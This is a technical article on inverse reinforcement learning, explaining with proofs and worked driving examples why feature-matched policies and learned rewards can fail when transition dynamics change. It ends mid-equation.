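# Why feature-matched policies fail when transition dynamics change, and what demonstrations from several environments can repair

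## Feature matching and changes in transition dynamics

Feature matching is a way for a machine to learn a task from demonstrations by a person or another system. The learner describes behaviour by a list of measurable features, such as travel time or the number of collisions, and looks for a way of acting whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's goals depend only on those features, the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing how much each feature counts. This result holds in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can fail where the same actions have different consequences. Researchers are increasingly studying when demonstrations from several environments can make up for this.

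Suppose a learner has watched a careful driver on dry roads and must then drive on ice. The aims are still to arrive soon and hit nothing, but the right actions change. According to the British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, stopping distances are at least twice as long in the wet as on dry roads, and up to ten times as long in icy or snowy weather. On ice, drivers should keep their speed low and brake very gently. A learner that brakes where the dry-road driver braked will slide into the car in front. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a driverless taxi system that changes its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction.

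### States, rewards and features

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the transition dynamics. In the driving case, the state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the action might be a press on the brake, and T gives the probabilities of where the car will be a moment later, which change when the road is icy.

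A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, and the value of a policy is its expected sum of discounted rewards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed feature matching for rewards that are linear in known features:

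R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a).

The learner knows the features φ. In highway driving one of them might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The feature weights w, which set the trade-off, are unknown. Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the expectation:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t, a_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)] = w · μ(π).

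The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of a policy π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If a feature equals 1 whenever a car is in the middle lane, and γ = 0.9, a car that always stays in that lane has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore look for a policy whose feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, and ε then limits how much the two policies can differ in reward. But μ depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the same braking habits produce different feature expectations on a dry road and on ice.

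The method is a branch of inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as searching for the reward that best explains observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead searches for a good policy given a reward. In an early application, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They also pointed out that many policies can share the same feature totals, and that many weights make the same behaviour optimal, including weights of zero, under which all policies are equally good. To resolve the first ambiguity, they chose, from all the distributions over routes with the right totals, the one that adds no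 further preference for any particular route.

### Two models of the demonstrator

How much the demonstrations reveal about the weights depends on how the demonstrator turns weights into actions. Both common models start from the quantity

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

which is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value V of carrying on from wherever the action leads.

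A strictly optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this behaviour does not vary smoothly with the reward. The chosen action can stay the same as the reward changes, then switch when another action's Q-value becomes higher. An observer learns which action had the highest Q-value, but not how far it exceeded the others.

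An entropy-regularised demonstrator takes better actions more often but every action sometimes. This demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step. The best policy then follows a softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

where the value inside Q now includes the bonus. The number λ sets how random the behaviour is. If two actions differ in Q by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time when λ = 1, about 55% of the time when λ = 5, and almost always when λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero the strict optimiser returns. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

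λ log[π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

so an observer who knows λ can read the margins off the action frequencies. This makes the model attractive for theory. It also has some claim to realism: Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the randomness as a stand-in for bounded rationality, the tendency of people to choose well but not perfectly. Even so, Q mixes the immediate reward with whatever the dynamics bring later, and some changes to the reward, which researchers call potential shaping, leave every choice as it was.

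Abbeel and Ng needed neither model. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise the reward but may not succeed. Feature matching reproduces the demonstrator's performance, whether it is good or bad.

### When only the dynamics change

In the transfer problem, the learner observes the demonstrator in the demonstration environment and must act in the deployment environment. The two environments have the same states, actions, features and true weights, and differ only in their transition dynamics T. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also lets the discount factor and the degree of randomness change. Its opening example is a driver who demonstrates on a closed test track for a car that will run on city streets.

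Differences of this kind are common in robotics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a laboratory can easily alter the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles. Each new demonstration, however, takes a skilled operator's time. Most robot learning also begins in a simulator, and no simulator is exact. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the resulting mismatch in transition probabilities the dynamics gap in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Engineers must enter values for friction and inertia, which are hard to measure and may drift. A battery's voltage also drops under load, and few simulators model this, so real motors deliver less torque than simulated ones.

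Closing a street changes the transition dynamics of a road network, because an action that used to lead somewhere no longer does. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) tests such a change by removing one road link, recomputing the features and applying already trained models to the altered network. The predicted detours looked sensible, but there was no data on what drivers would have done.

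The phrase "same reward" needs care because a feature can refer to an action. Gentle braking is worth more on ice than on a dry road, so a reward for gentle braking itself partly encodes the old dynamics. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) therefore consider only rewards that depend on states alone in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Villin and colleagues and Hao and colleagues also allow rewards that depend on actions, and assume that the true reward stays the same when the dynamics change.

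The measure of success is the loss, which is the best true reward that any policy could earn in the deployment environment minus what the learner's policy earns there. Roboticists often use a different measure, the performance gap, which Aljalbout and colleagues define as the absolute difference between one policy's reward in simulation and in reality. A policy can have a small performance gap and a large loss. For example, a car that never exceeds walking pace may earn the same reward in simulation and in reality, but its loss is large wherever faster driving would be safe.

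### Policy reuse, re-matching and re-planning

A learner in a new environment can keep the old policy (policy reuse), search for a new policy that reproduces the demonstrator's old feature expectations under the new dynamics (re-matching), or use the learned reward weights to compute a new optimal policy (re-planning). A small example with invented numbers shows how these options differ. A driver approaching a queue of cars can brake late or early. The two features, delay and collision, are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and their true weights are −0.1 and −0.9.

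| Road | Braking | Delay | Chance of collision | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Late | 0.2 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Dry | Early | 0.6 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Ice | Late | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.47 |
| Ice | Early | 0.6 | 0 | −0.06 |

The demonstrator brakes late on the dry road. Reusing that policy on ice earns −0.47 when −0.06 was available, a loss of 0.41. The actions that reach a goal depend on the dynamics, and a copied policy contains only the actions, not the goal. Policies trained in simulators have a further weakness because they may have learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

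A learner that re-matches aims for the demonstrator's totals, a delay of 0.2 with no collisions, but on ice no policy achieves both. If the learner settles for the nearest mixture in straight-line distance, it brakes early about 61% of the time, crashes in roughly one approach out of five, and loses 0.16. This distance treats a unit of delay and a unit of collision as equally bad because the learner does not know the weights. In a single environment an exact match always exists, since the demonstrator's own policy is one. Viano and colleagues point out that this argument fails when the dynamics differ, and that a match then exists only under a separate condition. Even an exact match can be wasteful. If the demonstrator had driven on ice and the learner on the dry road, the learner could match the totals exactly by braking early, but it would lose 0.04 for no benefit.

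With the true weights, a learner that re-plans on ice brakes early, which is optimal, and loses nothing. But the dry-road demonstrations carry no information about the second weight, because neither way of braking led to a collision there. Weights of −0.1 and 0 explain the demonstrations just as well as the true weights, under either model of the demonstrator. A learner that optimises those weights on ice brakes late and loses 0.41, the same as if it had copied the old policy. An unidentified direction is a change to the weights that does not alter the demonstrator's behaviour in the demonstration environment. How well re-planning works depends on which weights the learner happens to choose along such directions. In richer problems, the fault is harder to spot than a missing penalty for crashes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement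 Learning*, describe learned rewards shaped by the old dynamics. These rewards yield optimal behaviour in the original environment but may not do so when the dynamics change.

### Why researchers expected rewards to transfer

The case for re-planning dates back to the start of inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi credit Stuart Russell, who introduced the field in 1998, with observing that a reward is inherently easier to transfer than a policy. Even a slight change in the noise of the transitions can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward describes the goal, which the change does not affect. Fu and colleagues likewise call a policy a "less portable representation".

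Cao and colleagues cite a similar argument from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift whenever government policy does, so a model fitted to past decisions will mislead anyone who uses it to judge a new policy. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the particular rewards that people face, not just a reward that fits their past behaviour. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make the same point about traffic in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, where a reward that reproduces the routes drivers take today may not predict how they will respond to a toll or a closure.

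Abbeel and Ng repeated the optimistic view in the paper that introduced feature matching, writing that all of reinforcement learning presupposes the reward to be the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They gave this as their reason for learning a reward. But they also say that their guarantee needs only an approximate match of feature expectations, and that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward. The argument for transfer is about the true reward, while feature matching returns a policy and the weights used in the search for it.

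Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the optimal policy for that reward has a loss of at most ε under each of those dynamics. They count the entropy bonus as part of the reward. If we leave that bonus out of the braking example, the weights −0.1 and 0 meet this definition on dry roads with ε = 0, but on ice they don't meet it for any ε below 0.41.

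## Proof that matching works in one environment, and why it stops there

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let μ_E stand for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a straight-line distance ε of them. With ‖·‖₂ for the length of a vector, any weights w of length at most 1 give

|value of π̃ − value of the demonstrator's policy|  
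= |w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E|  
= |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)|  
≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂  
≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first equality uses the earlier result that a policy's value is w · μ, and the next line collects terms. The third step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The last line substitutes the bounds on w and on the gap.

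The limit on w only sets a scale, because doubling every weight doubles every policy's value and leaves the best policy unchanged. Abbeel and Ng keep each feature between 0 and 1 and assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The reward at any step then stays between −1 and 1, and the length of w is at most 1. For example, weights of 0.2 and −0.8 have a length of about 0.82, so a gap of 0.1 in the feature expectations can lower a policy's value by at most 0.082.

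The inequality holds for all such weights, so the learner does not need to know them. A learner that knows only the length of w cannot get a tighter bound, because if w points along the gap between the two vectors, the difference in value equals the length of the gap times the length of w.

A learner that matches a poor demonstrator also does poorly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the learner knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. Their learner looks for the policy that beats the demonstrator by the most under the least favourable weights with those signs. If some policy does better on every feature, the learner can outperform the demonstrator without knowing how much each feature matters.

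### Finding a matching policy

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing weights and planning. Their max-margin algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it and its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

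Step 2 searches for a reward on which the demonstrator outscores every policy the learner has tried. This reward is a guess at what the demonstrator cares about. Step 4 finds the policy that scores highest on it. If the new policy still falls short of the demonstrator on some other set of weights, the next round will find those weights.

When the loop stops, at least one policy in the list comes within ε of the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Which policy that is depends on the weights, which the learner still doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could inspect the policies and choose one, which would require checking at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of the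 individual policies' feature expectations, so the learner can choose probabilities that bring them within ε of μ_E.

They also describe a simpler version, the projection method, which tracks a single point μ̄. In each round it sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄, finds the best policy for those weights, and moves μ̄ along the line towards that policy's feature expectations, to the point closest to μ_E.

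### How many rounds and demonstrations it takes

The projection method makes it easy to see why the loop ends. The planner finds the policy that reaches furthest in the direction of μ_E. The demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates, so the new point reaches at least as far as μ_E, and the line towards it passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ was. No two points are more than √k/(1 − γ) apart, because each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). While the distance is still above ε, each round therefore multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)). Both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

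n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. Take 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest total reward possible under these assumptions. The argument then allows for about 11,000 rounds, each with its own planning problem. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 in their driving simulator, which had 15 features, and then picked a policy by eye.

Later work lowered the bound on the number of rounds. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Known results about that algorithm remove the logarithm from the bound. In a variant that also takes probability away from unhelpful policies, the number of rounds needed grows only with log(1/ε). Syed and Schapire's method replaces the factor k with ln k. This makes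 hardly any difference with 15 features, but with 1,000 features and the same ε it cuts the limit from over a million rounds to about 28,000.

So far the learner has known μ_E exactly. In practice it averages the feature totals over m demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies a standard limit on sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality, to each feature, and then requires all k averages to be accurate together. For the same 15 features and δ = 0.05 the formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. The driving experiment used one, which lasted two minutes. The formula has to cover the worst possible environment and weights, so it is a poor guide to how many demonstrations a particular task needs.

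The factor k at the front comes from converting errors in single features into a straight-line distance. Syed and Schapire avoid this conversion, so their bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a bound with the same logarithmic growth for problems that include an entropy bonus or safety constraints. In all of these bounds, halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that a faster rate is possible for entropy-regularised demonstrators with linear rewards. The error there is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's. It falls in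 proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

More demonstrations give a better estimate of how the demonstrator behaves in the demonstration environment, but they don't show what the same behaviour would lead to in any other environment.

### Where the old dynamics enter the proof

The Cauchy–Schwarz step is true of any two vectors, so it does not depend on an environment. The feature expectations do, as with braking on dry roads and on ice. With a subscript to mark the dynamics, the learner's match reads

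‖μ_T(π̃) − μ_T(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The same T runs through the whole algorithm. It generates the demonstrations behind μ_E, the planner in step 4 uses it to find the best policy, and it determines that policy's feature expectations.

Suppose the dynamics change to T′ while both policies stay as they were. The inequality becomes

|w · μ_T′(π̃) − w · μ_T′(π_E)| ≤ ‖μ_T′(π̃) − μ_T′(π_E)‖₂.

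This still holds, but both sides have changed, and the learner has never measured the right-hand side. Two policies with identical feature totals under T can have very different totals under T′, so ε no longer limits the difference in value.

There is a further problem with using the demonstrator's old policy as the standard, because it may itself be a bad policy under T′. The learner's loss splits into two parts:

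loss = (best value under T′ − value of π_E under T′) + (value of π_E under T′ − value of π̃ under T′).

A small ε limits neither of them. A learner that copied the demonstrator perfectly would remove the second part and keep the first.

Textbooks still present feature matching as the way to deal with unknown weights. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it is enough to match the demonstrator's feature expectations within a small tolerance, without recovering the true weights. That is correct as long as the environment stays the same. The textbook's condition is stricter than Abbeel and Ng's, because the match must hold from every starting state and not just on average. Such a match would still hold if the learner started elsewhere, because an average of gaps that are all below ε is also below ε. It would not hold if the transition dynamics changed, because that alters the feature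 expectations from each starting state.

Re-matching keeps part of the guarantee. If a learner finds a policy π̃ with μ_T′(π̃) within ε of μ_T(π_E), that policy will earn within ε of what the demonstrator earned in the demonstration environment. The earlier proof still applies because it only requires the two vectors to be close. But as the braking example showed, such a policy may not exist, or may earn less than the best one available.

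The proof does not justify re-planning either, because its guarantee does not cover the learned weights. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment illustrates what can go wrong. In one of the five driving styles, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learner matched this by spending all of its time in the middle lane. The weights behind its policy were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right lane, but only about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner using only these lane weights would leave the road rather than change lanes. The demonstration could not have corrected this, because the demonstrator never chose between another lane and the grass.

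### The shape of the attainable set

A policy's feature expectations in an environment are a point in a space with one axis per feature. If a learner can reach two points, it can also reach every point on the line between them by choosing at random between the two policies at the start of each run. The set of attainable points is therefore convex. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ of these, or about 95 trillion, although many of them may share a point or fall inside the set. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this makes computing the whole set infeasible, and that the algorithm needs to solve only one planning problem per round.

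The weights are a direction in the same space, and the best policy corresponds to the point of the set furthest in that direction. If the set is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, moving the weights at right angles to the sheet adds the same amount to every policy's value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A direction d is called flat if d · μ_T(π) is the same for all policies π. A flat direction is always unidentified, because a strict optimiser and an entropy-regularised demonstrator each behave the same way with weights w as with weights w + d.

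How the dynamics shape this set is easiest to see with the most detailed features possible, one for each pair of a state and an action. The vector μ then records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. These numbers must balance. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain in their 2023 paper, a vector of non-negative numbers is attainable exactly when it satisfies one flow equation for each state s. For the discounted totals used here, the equation is

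Σ_a μ(s, a) = ν₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} T(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where ν₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts all visits to s. On the right are the two ways to get there, by starting in s or by arriving from somewhere else. The transition probabilities appear in every equation, so when they change, the attainable set generally changes too.

Each equation takes away one dimension. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that, with |S| states and |A| actions, the set has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions in a space of |S||A|. With 20 states and 5 actions, it fills 80 dimensions out of 100. The set is flat in the other 20 directions, one per state, which are the potential-shaping changes mentioned earlier. They also show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when their projections onto the directions of the set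 point the same way, so the part of a reward at right angles to the set does not affect the ranking.

When the dynamics change, the set tilts. A direction that was at right angles to the old set may run along the new one, and the reward along that direction then affects which policy is best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper gives an extreme example with two states. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the next state is the zero-reward one with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Every policy spends equally long in the good state, so the demonstrator has no reason to prefer any action. A reward with the opposite sign explains this behaviour just as well. In a new environment, one action taken in the good state leads out of it, and every other choice in either state leads to the good state. A learner with the reversed reward will tend to choose the action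 that leaves the good state.

Villin and colleagues describe flatness for entropy-regularised demonstrators using the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the weights. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change to the weights in that direction visibly alters the demonstrator's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that component of the weights. If the curvature is zero, the learner cannot estimate the component from any number of demonstrations under the same dynamics.

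### An example with grass and water

In a made-up problem small enough to check by hand, a driver makes a single choice between a road and a shortcut. The two features record whether the car ends up on grass and whether it ends up in water. The road avoids both, so its feature expectations are (0, 0). The shortcut leads to grass or water with equal probability, so its feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). The true weights are 0.2 for grass and −0.8 for water, so the driver somewhat likes grass and strongly wants to avoid water.

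Suppose a learner has these weights the wrong way round, with −0.8 for grass and 0.2 for water. The shortcut is then worth

true weights: 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3  
wrong weights: −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3.

Under both sets of weights, the road is worth 0 and a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p is worth −0.3p, so every policy has the same value under both. The attainable set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the true weights minus the wrong ones equal (1, −1), which is perpendicular to that segment.

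With either set of weights, a strictly optimal demonstrator always takes the road, and an entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1 takes the shortcut about 43% of the time. The learner therefore cannot tell from either demonstrator's behaviour which set of weights produced it.

The table gives the loss from each response to three possible changes in the dynamics. The demonstrator is strictly optimal, so the policy to reuse is "take the road" and the totals to re-match are (0, 0).

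| Change | Road | Shortcut | Best true reward | Loss: policy reuse | Loss: re-matching | Loss: re-planning with wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut all grass | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut all water | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Road flooded, shortcut all grass | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the shortcut is all grass, it is now the better route, but all three learners stay on the road and earn 0.2 less than they could. The learner that re-matches stays there because the road reproduces the demonstrator's totals exactly. It earns what the demonstrator used to earn, as the proof guarantees, but that is less than the best possible in the new environment.

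If the shortcut is all water, the road is still best. The old policy and the re-matched one both take the road and lose nothing. The learner that re-plans with the wrong weights calculates a gain of 0.2 from the water, takes the shortcut, and loses 0.8. Re-planning with the learned reward therefore does worse than copying the old policy, even though that reward explained the demonstrations perfectly.

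Flooding the road hurts all three. Policy reuse drives into the water and earns −0.8 when 0.2 was available. The learner with the wrong weights does the same because its weights favor that route. Re-matching can no longer reach (0, 0), because every trip now ends on grass or in water. The attainable set is now the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and its nearest point to the target is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The learner therefore takes each route half the time and earns −0.3 on average, 0.5 less than the best available. Its feature totals are still about 0.71 away from the target.

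Re-planning with the true weights loses nothing in any row, but the demonstrations don't fully identify those weights. If the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known λ, they reveal only that the two weights sum to −0.6, and a strict optimiser's demonstrations reveal even less. The right route in the flooded case depends on the difference between the weights, which demonstrations in a suitable second environment could determine.

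The wrong weights in the table are an unlucky choice that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would not produce. Suppose it starts from the policy that always takes the shortcut. Step 2 finds the weights of length at most 1 that most strongly favour the demonstrator's (0, 0) over the shortcut's (0.5, 0.5). These are about −0.71 for both features, so grass and water are penalised equally. The best policy for those weights takes the road, which matches the demonstrator exactly, and the loop stops in the next round.

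This happens in general if the learner knows μ_E exactly. The projection method's weights are the difference between two attainable points, so they have no component in a flat direction. The method in effect sets the unknown part of the weights to zero, but in the example that part is not zero, since the true weights are (−0.3, −0.3) plus (0.5, −0.5).

Equal weights happen to do better than the wrong ones here. With equal weights, the planner still rejects the all-grass shortcut and loses 0.2, but it correctly avoids the all-water shortcut and loses nothing. When the road floods, both routes score the same, so the loss is 0 or 1.0 depending on how the planner breaks the tie.

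### Two roads with the same features

The policy-reuse losses in the table assume that the learner has the demonstrator's own policy, which feature matching does not guarantee. For example, the original problem could have a second road, also with feature expectations of (0, 0). If the demonstrator always takes the first road and the learner always takes the second, the learner matches perfectly (ε = 0) and earns the same reward. If only the second road then floods, the demonstrator's policy still earns 0, the best available, while the learner drives into the water and loses 0.8. The distance between their feature expectations rises from 0 to 1.

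Matching features is therefore weaker than matching behaviour, and the difference can be very large when there are few features. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study used 22 route counts for a network with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them, so drivers with very different habits could produce the same averages. Their rule for choosing among matching behaviours would split the trips evenly between two equivalent roads. The learner would then lose 0.4 on average after the flood, which is half the worst-case loss but still more than a copy of the demonstrator would lose.

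More detailed features close this gap. With one feature for each state-action pair, the feature expectations determine the policy in every state it visits, so a policy that matches them exactly has to use the same road. However, this requires learning many more weights.

The entropy-regularised model offers another way to get from features to behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper proves that if the demonstrator fits this model and the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator's value, entropy bonus included, then the average difference between their action probabilities, summed over actions, is at most √(2ε/λ). But a driver who fits the model and whose reward is the same on both roads would use them equally often. A driver who always takes the first road must care about something missing from the feature list. The average is also taken over the states that the demonstrator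 visits under the old dynamics, so it doesn't limit how much the two policies differ in a state that can be reached only under the new dynamics.

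## Theory: what demonstrations in one environment leave undetermined

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, meaning the probability of every action in every state. Suppose it also knows the transition dynamics and, if the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, the value of λ. Even without sampling error, many different rewards fit the policy.

The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

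R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run the added terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Only the term for the starting state remains, and the agent does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Programmers use shaping to speed up training when the real reward comes only at the end of a long task. In inverse reinforcement learning, shaping is a problem because the learner cannot tell a shaped reward from the original. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to entropy-regularised agents and shows that shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves their policies unchanged.

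### One free number per state

The second half of that result rests on a theorem by Cao and colleagues. Let V(s) be the value of state s to an entropy-regularised demonstrator, with the bonus for randomness included. The softmax rule then becomes λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v is the demonstrator's value function V. The theorem is that this works for any v at all. Whatever numbers the learner puts in for v, the resulting reward f has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function. The learner observes π but not v, so it cannot rule out any of these rewards.

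To prove this, we first check that v is a value function for f. If v(s) is the value of continuing from state s, the Q-values for f are λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Under the softmax rule, the value of a state is λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which equals v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a | s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the last term is zero and the value is v(s), as required. We must also rule out any other value function for the same reward. Let g(s) be the difference between another value function and v, divided by λ. Cao and colleagues show that the smallest value of g is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, it cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the largest value cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

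The attainable set has one flat direction for each state, corresponding to the freely chosen value of v there, so an environment with 20 states has 20 flat directions. One direction is harmless in every environment, because raising v equally in all states only adds a constant to the reward. The other 19 may matter when the dynamics change.

Setting v to zero gives a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly but can transfer badly. The reward becomes λ log π(a | s), which scores each action by how often the demonstrator took it in state s. This formula doesn't depend on the dynamics, so a planner that uses the same λ will reproduce the old policy in every environment. Fu and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can arrive at this kind of reward. Their method trains a reward by having a classifier tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and it converges to log π(a |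 s) if the reward may be any function of states and actions.

Some researchers drop the bonus for randomness and assume a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator, who applies the softmax rule to ordinary Q-values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this demonstrator leaves the same changes to the reward undetermined.

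### How a harmless change becomes harmful

A shaping term that refers to the next state s′ is safe under any dynamics, because the cancellation works for every sequence of states, however the agent came to follow it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added term is safe for all rewards and all dynamics. The difficulty arises when the learned reward depends only on the current state and action. It then cannot contain Φ(s′) itself, only the average of Φ(s′) under the old dynamics:

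γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the dynamics change to T′, this number stays as it was, while the cancellation now requires the average under T′. What remains is

γ Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′),

a bonus or penalty on particular actions that has nothing to do with the demonstrator's goal.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and from both the agent returns to S. The true reward is 1 for each return from A and −1 for each return from B, so the agent should always choose a. If Φ is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, and γ = 1, shaping moves each reward one step earlier. Action a in S now gives 1, action b gives −1, and the returns give 0, so the best policy is the same. But if a new environment swaps the two actions, so that a leads to B, a learner with the shaped reward still chooses a. Its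 true reward is then −1 on every round trip, when choosing b would give 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2023 paper that a learned reward can be relied on under arbitrary new transition dynamics only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. A weaker condition can be enough for a learner that will face only a few known environments. For instance, the leftover term is zero if the new dynamics move probability only between states where Φ is equal.

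The same expression shows when it is safe to reuse a policy. Adamczyk and colleagues construct the reward for which an old policy remains optimal under new dynamics. It is the true reward plus the leftover term above, with the demonstrator's value function V in place of Φ. The old policy therefore remains optimal under the true reward if the change only swaps outcomes that were equally valuable to the demonstrator. For example, reusing a driving policy is safe if the change leads to a detour of the same length, but not if it makes the car skid into the one in front.

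### Which feature weights stay unknown

With linear features, adding a vector d to the weights adds d · φ(s, a) to the reward. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with known λ, the direction d is therefore unidentified exactly when some function Φ satisfies

d · φ(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

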